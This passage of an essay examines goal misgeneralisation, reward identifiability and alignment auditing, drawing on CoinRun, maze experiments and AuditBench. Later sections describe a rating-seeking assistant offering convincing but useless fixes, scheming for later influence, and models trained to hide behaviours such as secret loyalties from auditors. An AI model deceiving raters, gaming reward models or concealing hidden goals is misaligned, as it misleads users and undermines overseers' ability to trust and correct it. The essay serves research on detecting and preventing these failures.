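| Straight to the coin | 9 | 7 |
| To the middle, back to the start, then to the coin | 7.29 | 5.29 |
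| Waiting at the start forever | 0 | −2 |

Every total falls by 2, the potential of the starting square, because the other potentials cancel out. The ranking of routes therefore stays the same. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, together, they rescale the total and add a constant for each starting state.

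Many more reward functions fit an agent's behaviour when it is observed in only a single environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimal policy is compatible with any reward function that makes the same actions best, however much it changes the values of those actions. An agent that acts with some randomness reveals more, because the probabilities of its actions indicate how much better one is than another. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an observer can still assign any value to each state and find a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy.

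*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work to a more general setting. In a fixed environment, this kind of behaviour determines the reward function except for potential shaping and changes to rewards in situations the agent never encounters. The second exception applies to CoinRun, because levels with the coin in the middle never occurred in training. A reward function that fits the training behaviour can therefore assign any reward in those levels, including 10 for reaching the wall and nothing for the coin.

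### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

In the corridor, R₁ and R₂ make the same actions best in every situation, so mistaking one for the other does no harm to someone who wants an optimal agent. But "reach the coin" and "go right" require different actions as soon as the coin moves. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the harmless kind of ambiguity representational and the harmful kind experimental.

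Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result that someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for all reward functions R and R′,

f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

Whether ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on how the learned goal is used as well as on the data. Either goal works equally well for computing an optimal policy for the original CoinRun levels, but not for levels where the coin has been moved.

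*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. The definition deliberately doesn't require the converse, so some policies may be optimal for the intended goal but not for the proxy. Even so, training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

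A change less visible than a moved coin can also make the ambiguity harmful. Suppose that in training, a jump ends the game on a platform or in a pit with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for the platform and 0 for the pit, and another gives the reverse. Both give the jump an average reward of 5, so both favour it over a safe step worth 3. Now suppose a new environment changes only the probabilities, so that the jump reaches the platform 90% of the time. The jump's average reward becomes 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so the second now favours the safe step.

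Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change, the inferred reward function can give any average reward in the new environment. This holds even if the observer has learned the exact long-run value of every action in the old one. The result requires reward functions that can depend on the outcome of an action, as in the jump example.

Observing an agent in several environments can remove much of the harmful ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability*, the number of environments needed by an observer who can choose any environment grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses an earlier result that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. It adds that this fails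 if shaping the reward with a different potential in each environment can give the same reward function in both.

In CoinRun, choosing an environment that can tell the possible goals apart means moving the coin, which produces shifted data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training that seeks out situations that distinguish between goals, but even this training must be able to generate those situations.

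Armstrong and colleagues show that very little information can be missing once such situations are available. They ran an agent in 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards there. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Another agent, trained on the average of the two candidates with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. Because the paper doesn't disclose how ACE works, it is hard to judge whether it would find the right two candidates in a less familiar game.

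### A policy as a reward plus a planner

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because they are concerned with AI systems that would infer what people want from what they do, and people make systematic mistakes.

1. **A policy has two unknown components.** One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the result, π = p(R).

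2. **Every reward function fits every policy.** For any policy π, one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Without some restriction on planners, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

3. **Very different pairs produce the same policy.** Suppose an agent at a fork always goes right. At least three readings fit:

| Planner | Reward for right | Reward for left | Action |
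| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Right |
| Indifferent: goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Right |

The same construction works for any policy. If the reward is 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for every other action, a planner that maximises immediate reward will reproduce the policy. If the rewards are negated, a planner that minimises immediate reward will also reproduce it, which is the anti-rational reading.

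4. **These readings are among the simplest.** Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy from them, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs above takes only a few extra instructions once the policy is written down, so each is close to the minimum.

5. **The sensible reading is probably longer.** A sensible account of a person has to say when and how far that person departs from rationality. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so choosing one account takes information that the behaviour does not contain.

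6. **Simplicity cannot determine the sign.** Even if the sensible pair (p, R) were short, reversing both parts would give a pair (−p, −R) that is almost equally short and produces the same policy. Here −p is the planner that treats any reward function as if its signs were reversed.

A preference for simple explanations therefore favours the degenerate readings over the sensible one, or at best does not distinguish the sensible one from its opposite. Steps 2 and 3 are almost trivial to prove. Steps 4 and 6 hold in any language that can express the basic operations briefly. Step 5 is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments.

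Goals make behaviour much easier to describe, but this doesn't single out the sensible reading. When two hockey teams change ends, a description of which net each team attacks needs only a small correction, while a list of movements has to be rewritten from scratch. If the shortest description of a policy uses a goal, the indifferent planner can contain that whole description, have a reward of zero, and still be no more than a few instructions longer than the sensible pair.

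All these readings predict the same action in every situation, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy. The ambiguity therefore doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behaviour, but it can cause harm when someone extracts the reward function and gives it to a different planner. For example, an assistant that maximised a person's sign-reversed preferences would work against that person. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem about an assistant with no information about the reward function. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

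Observers of a trained agent usually know only part of its policy, so their predictions can depend on what they assume about its planner. The CoinRun agent's goal may be the right-hand end, or it may be the coin, with a planner that treats the right-hand end as the place where coins are. Both explanations fit an agent that runs past a coin, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do if engineers made it better at locating coins without changing its goal.

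Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation avoids this problem by assuming a type of planner. It compares how probable an agent's path is under two models, one that pursues some goal fairly competently and one that follows a fixed rule. They tested this on simulated paths in a grid. For a path that led to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking model and 30 under the fixed-rule model, so the definition classified the path as goal-directed. For a policy that mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the fixed rule. The comparison separates pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, but the goal-seeking model does not allow for a competent agent with a false belief about where the goal is. Langosco and colleagues also note that the calculation quickly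 becomes intractable in large environments.

### Looking inside the agent

One could reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that engineers can inspect a trained network as well as observe its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility using a poker hand. Alice holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

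We could tell them apart by looking at Alice's algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone reading the code would know which Alice was playing for money, as long as a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. A neural network has no such labels, so we have to work out what its parts represent, as with the features in the biography classifier.

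In CoinRun, one internal part of the agent does have a clear meaning and can be tested. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is good evidence that the critic had not learned to assign value to the coin.

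The critic was a worse guide to what the agent would do. Its estimates peaked when the agent was just to the left of the end wall, which suggests the goal was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate fell. Someone who took the critic's peak as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or come back.

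Internal evidence may still be useful despite this, since the critic does not choose the actions. But no part of the actor, which does, is trained specifically to represent its goal. The goal might be spread over many components, or be only a summary that people find useful. Engineers could add assumptions about what counts as a goal, for instance that goals change more slowly than beliefs as new observations arrive. Such an assumption could rule out some of the degenerate readings, but it would come from people's understanding of goals, not from the network.

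Experiments on the actor might also fail to show which goal the CoinRun agent learned. Suppose engineers ablated every feature that responds to coins, and the agent ran right exactly as before. Its goal could be the right-hand end, or it could be the coin, if the agent always expects the coin to be there and so doesn't need to see it. To separate the two, engineers would have to find a representation of the expected coin position and show that changing it redirects the agent.

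### Agents without a single goal

A trained agent need not have a single goal, so searching for its true goal may be a mistake. In CoinRun, the agent's actor and critic point to different goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the moved coin less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The coin may therefore have had some influence, although "go right" describes most of what the agent did.

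A second game gives clearer evidence of mixed behaviour. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is closer to a collection of habits than to one goal.

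Changing the training data can also shift an agent gradually from one goal to another. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze and varied the size of the corner region where the cheese could appear. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. The question of whether the goal was "the cheese" or "the corner" has no clear answer for the agents in between.

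Still, attributing a goal to an agent can be useful. The tendency to go right appeared in repeated training runs and predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour in levels it had never seen, including those with a permeable wall. A goal can summarise behaviour well even if no part of the network stores it, though how well can vary between agents.

A repair that works by finding an agent's goal and replacing it may fail if the agent has no single goal. Designers would still need to know what the agent will do when the coin is moved. They cannot learn this from the original CoinRun levels, because an agent with several competing tendencies could behave in those levels exactly like one that pursues the coin.

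## Which assumptions hold for learned goals

Suppose a company wants a helpful assistant, so it trains a language model by having people rate its answers and rewarding high ratings. If the most helpful answer gets the highest rating in every training case, a model that pursues high ratings earns as much reward as one that pursues helpfulness. Helpfulness is the intended goal, high ratings are a proxy goal, and the two are completely correlated in training.

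They differ when an answer can fool the raters. Suppose a user asks the assistant to fix a program, but the assistant can't find the bug. It can admit this or offer a change that looks convincing but does nothing. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Actual help | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits that it couldn't find the bug | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Offers a convincing but useless change | 0.1 | 0.9 |

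An assistant that pursues helpfulness admits failure, while one that pursues ratings offers the useless change. If training includes no request like this, the designers need an assumption to choose between the goals. All four assumptions behind classifier repair have counterparts for goals, but some carry over much better than others.

### Early proxies and late ones

For goals, "learned first" means the agent pursues the proxy early in training and the intended goal only later. Its early failures would then mark the situations where the two goals differ, as JTT treats a weak classifier's errors as distinguishing examples.

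*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports this order in a small grid world. A mouse moves through an empty 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for shorter routes. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and in a random square in the rest.

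At first, the agents moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed steadily for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route. They went straight to the cheese only later. The agents learned to go to the corner before they learned to go to the cheese, even though more than half the training levels distinguished the two goals.

The order varied between settings. Every agent started with the crude drift up and left, but with some settings the agents then went directly to pursuing the cheese. Elliott and colleagues chose their main setting because it most often produced all the stages, so their results don't show how common the corner-seeking stage is elsewhere.

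Goals that concern training itself probably arise in a different order. A language model trains on many helpful answers before anyone rates its own, and it can imitate them without having learned about raters. It can't pursue ratings until it has learned that they exist and roughly what earns them. The assistant may therefore learn the intended goal before the proxy.

AI safety researchers also worry about scheming, which could arise later still. A scheming model has a goal unrelated to its task, such as influence after training ends, and understands its training well enough to earn high ratings as a means to that goal.

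*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) shows that a model can learn about its training before it learns a matching goal. The researchers taught a language model about the systematic errors of reward models, networks that predict human ratings and replace the raters during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also began exploiting others that training had never rewarded, as if it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. Because the researchers produced this order deliberately, the result is evidence that it is possible, not that ordinary training leads to it. Marty and colleagues saw something similar in classifiers, which switched to an unreliable rule only once they had enough data to learn it.

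The assumption has moderate support for simple proxies in small worlds, such as always going to the same place, but little for goals that involve ratings or training. Relying on it could backfire for the assistant, because a repair that rejected whatever the model learned first would push the model away from helpfulness and towards ratings.

### Searching for high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an agent's failures without assuming anything about the order of learning. They measure failure by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

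regret(policy, level) = highest expected reward in the level − policy's expected reward in the level

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose 0.1% of the levels are distinguishing, and an agent that pursues the proxy earns 0 in those levels and 1 in all the others. Its average is 0.999, so training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may well stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance of training, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is good enough for training.

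Their alternative is minimax regret. An adversary program searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. The proxy-seeking agent in the example has a regret of 1 in distinguishing levels, so the adversary would concentrate on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on every mix of the available levels.

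They tested the idea in three maze games.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

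Distinguishing levels made up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training mix. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, and was then tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

They compared ordinary training on the fixed mix with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels from the mix, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting square but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish. ACCEL could therefore vary an existing distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

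Both methods need to know the highest reward a level allows. One version estimated it from the best result the agent had achieved there, and another calculated it exactly with a path-finding program.

Agents trained the ordinary way pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%.

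Calculating regret exactly mattered most in the key game, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely earns a high reward by luck, so its best past result is lower than what is possible. The estimated regret is therefore too low in the levels that the adversary should choose.

Neither method could find distinguishing levels when the mix had none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits put the cheese anywhere. With this change, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the mix had no distinguishing levels, because its edits created the missing shifted data.

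The regret-based methods resemble JTT but avoid two of its problems. If the agent already pursues the cheese, its regret is low in distinguishing levels and the search does no harm. Searching for high regret also keeps out impossible levels, which could otherwise fill the adversary's selection as mislabelled images fill JTT's error set. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns nothing and regret is zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for low reward instead of high regret, the agents didn't become capable in any levels.

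In place of an assumption about the order of learning, the method has two stated conditions:

- Designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the search has found them, for instance in a simulator.
- The reward in those levels is correct, meaning that it favours the intended goal.

The assistant fails the second condition. Suppose a search measures regret in ratings and finds the request with the undiscoverable bug. Admitting failure has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the useless change has a regret of zero. Training on such requests would teach the assistant to stop admitting failure. If regret were measured in actual help, admitting failure would have a regret of zero and the useless change would have a regret of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the same search would repair the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding high-regret situations.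 That would improve the search but also make a wrong reward more damaging.

### The length of a goal

Whether it is reasonable to assume that the intended goal is simple depends on what the model already knows. Describing helpfulness from scratch would take a very long description, but a language model that has read about helpful people probably already has the concept, and a goal that refers to it can be short. Similarly, naming the intended feature in a prompt was often enough to move a fine-tuned classifier towards it.

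But the model probably has a concept of ratings too. Both goals are then short to describe, and the assumption depends on a small difference between them.

For grid worlds, Elliott and colleagues measured the difference. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, is lower when more settings of the network's weights near the trained ones perform about equally well. Over 25 agents it averaged 28 while they drifted up and left, 126 while they headed for the corner, and 329 once they pursued the cheese. They also prove that an idealised Bayesian learner, after n episodes, prefers the kind of policy with the smallest value of

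n × regret + λ × log n.

It therefore switches from a simple policy to a more complex one when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

The difference in λ between the corner and the cheese is about 203. If heading for the corner raises average regret by 0.1, the learner switches after about 20,000 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the increase is only 0.01 and the learner switches after about 250,000. If no levels distinguish the two, the regrets are equal and the learner never switches. These figures are illustrative, because Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

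In this grid world, the proxy is the simpler goal. But λ measures the complexity of the agent's whole policy, and an agent can go to a fixed corner without looking at the cheese. We can't infer from this whether a language model needs a more complex policy to be helpful than to be rated helpful.

How inputs are represented can also affect which goal an agent learns. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position across six input channels and gave the cheese only one, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. This made the dish more prominent in the input without making it a simpler goal.

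For language models, the debate about simplicity is mostly theoretical. It concerns three kinds of goal, which differ in how much a model has to work out in order to earn a high rating:

| Goal | Reasoning needed for a high rating |
| --- | --- |
| Be helpful | Work out what would help |
| Be rated helpful | Work out what raters will like |
| Gain influence later | Work out that high ratings now lead to influence later, then what raters will like |

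*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning (reasoning about one thing as a means to another). The essay argues that other goals with these two properties are also plausible. But helpfulness doesn't require such reasoning either, so the argument counts more against scheming than against helpfulness.

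Raters' mistakes give the goal of being rated helpful a further advantage over the goal of being helpful. In Waterbirds, a gull in a forest is still labelled "waterbird", so examples where bird and background disagree support the intended feature. When ratings and helpfulness disagree in the assistant's training, the reward follows the rating, which supports the proxy. Elliott and colleagues cite findings that reward models can learn to score longer answers and lists more highly. Suppose ratings depart from helpfulness in 5% of cases and a rating-seeking model can predict when. By the description-length calculation for classifiers, explaining the ratings by helpfulness takes 0.286 extra bits per case. Even if "be rated helpful" took 100 more bits to describe, its total would be shorter after about 350 cases.

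The argument that scheming is likely relies on the number of goals that could lead to it. If a model can earn high ratings to gain influence, it may do so whatever its goal is, so a very wide range of goals fits the training data. Suppose the chance that training produces a goal halves with each bit needed to describe it, that helpfulness takes 20 bits, and that 1,000 unrelated goals take 30 bits each. Each unrelated goal is then 1,024 times less likely than helpfulness, but together they are almost as likely.

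The main reply is that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning to connect its goal with its ratings, which training may penalise. If that reasoning adds the equivalent of another 10 bits, all 1,000 goals together are about a thousand times less likely than helpfulness. Performing well in training may also be a poor way to gain influence, in which case fewer goals would lead a model to do it. However, Elliott and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that for an agent trained in many environments, a general habit of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate good policy for each environment.

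Simplicity is a weak basis for choosing between the assistant's goals. The evidence that the proxy is simpler comes from a grid world with an unusually simple proxy. The evidence that helpfulness is short to describe applies about equally to being rated helpful. Lying and sycophancy are weak text features, which is a reason not to expect the assistant to learn the intended goal by default, but the experiments that showed this tested classifiers, not goals.

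### Staging the situations that matter

A small balanced sample works for learned goals if designers can create situations where the goals conflict and can score the results correctly. In the maze games, they only need to move the cheese. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough.

However, testing in only one or two such situations can mislead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training setting in the corner game, placing the cheese in each open square of the same maze. Some agents reached the cheese in most squares but failed in others. A test that missed those other squares would have suggested that the agent had learned the intended goal.

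Designers could plant bugs in programs, including some too subtle for the assistant to find, and have people who know where the bugs are score its answers. If they had one model that pursued helpfulness and another that pursued ratings, they could identify the helpful one with 99% confidence from five such cases, even if the scorers were wrong 10% of the time.

With a single model whose goal is unknown, the planted bugs provide weaker evidence. They can rule out the goal "be rated helpful by ordinary raters" but not "be rated helpful by whoever is scoring", because scorers who know about the bugs give their highest ratings to the most helpful answers. Training on the planted bugs might produce the second goal. That would be an improvement, since the model would no longer fool people about bugs the scorers know of, but the goal would still differ from helpfulness on questions where nobody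 knows the answer.

Other situations are too rare for a random sample to include them reliably. If the goals conflict in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 9.5% chance of including such a conflict (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. Searching for high regret would be faster, but only if the search can produce requests where the goals conflict and someone can score them.

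High-stakes behavior is even harder to test. Designers may want to know whether an assistant would misuse control of a company's accounts, but they can't safely give it real accounts to find out. They can use fake ones, but if the model can tell tests from real use, no test is fully representative of real use.

The small-sample assumption is still the best supported of the four, because moving the cheese or coin has repeatedly changed what agents pursue. This evidence covers goals whose conflicts designers can set up and score, but not goals that diverge only in rare or dangerous conditions.

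### Auditing a model for hidden goals

People can easily reject "be rated helpful" once someone correctly identifies it as the model's goal. Identifying the goal is harder, and researchers have tested whether auditors can do it by building models with hidden goals and asking the auditors to find them.

In the 2025 study, four teams investigated the model that exploited errors in reward models, without knowing what it had learned or how. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified its objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

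Unusually, the training data included documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit, so a team could read about its objective instead of inferring it from behaviour or activations. If an assistant were trained only on requests, answers and ratings, its training data would contain no such documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model and its datasets for others to test. But each person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives this and the varying skill of human auditors as reasons to automate audits.

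In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent as an auditor on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty or subtle opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through example conversations or invented documents, then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit it. Before the training against admission, models taught through documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test questions, and those taught through conversations on about 9%. The more effective of the two methods lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

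The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. It submitted up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in about 37% of runs. The best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this above 50%. A real auditor would also have to know which guess to believe, so these rates overstate how often an audit would identify the problem.

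Tools for looking inside the models gave mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, it raised the agent's success rate at detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, but for other behaviours its answers were often too vague or noisy to help. Sparse autoencoders were less useful overall, though they helped the agent find the same behaviour in a version where chat had never revealed it. Features for "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks" were among the most active on 50 ordinary prompts, so the agent asked the model about regulation and confirmed the behaviour.

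In another case, the model's output exposed part of its training data. The model effusively praised the work of users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that published the benchmark, and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool had the model generate user messages, it generated messages from a user who claimed to be an Anthropic researcher, because its training conversations had included such users. When the agent sent these messages back, the model responded with the same praise.

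Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often failed to improve the agent's results even when their output contained the answer. The agent used some tools too rarely, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

These audits test a weaker assumption than repair without shifted data needs. All 56 models clearly showed their behaviour in suitable conversations, and the auditor was free to look for those conversations. A successful auditor could therefore confirm its guess by finding a conversation that distinguished it from the alternatives. An auditor limited to requests where helpfulness and ratings agree could not confirm its guess this way.

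Looking inside the assistant might not show whether it aims to be helpful or to get high ratings, either. An auditor might find a feature that represents what the reader will think of an answer, but both kinds of assistant would need one, since a helpful assistant has to judge whether the user will understand its explanation. Telling "helpful" from "helpful as far as raters can see" would then be as hard as telling "true" from "true according to smart humans". Designers who suspected the problem before training could try inoculation prompting, adding an instruction to pursue high ratings during training, but they would have to guess the proxy correctly.

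Support for human judgment is therefore moderate where a hidden goal is strange, shows in behaviour that auditors can provoke, or leaves traces in the training data. Support is weak for the assistant. Even a successful audit doesn't show that it found everything, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also points out.

### Evidence that persuades others

Even if auditors identified the assistant's goal from its activations, they would still have to convince the people who decide whether to use the assistant. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince them. In the essay's example, a network is trained to report honestly what another AI system expects to happen. Its reports indicate that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but people can't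 see how, even after an explanation. According to the essay, such a warning probably wouldn't lead a company to withdraw a valuable system, however well the method had performed in tests.

This claim is about whether the warning would persuade people, not whether it is true. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence could trigger commitments a company had made in advance, or lead the employees who believe it to take more precautions. Researchers could also use a good detector to test ways of preventing the problem. If a system had already attempted sabotage, internal evidence could help show whether the attempt was deliberate.

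Its most important use may be to help people find inputs on which the system visibly misbehaves, as the autoencoder features did for AI regulation. Redwood Research warns that a search that pushes hard enough might make any model look bad. For the assistant, the persuasive evidence would be a distinguishing example in which it knowingly offers a useless fix to an ordinary request and gets a high rating for it.
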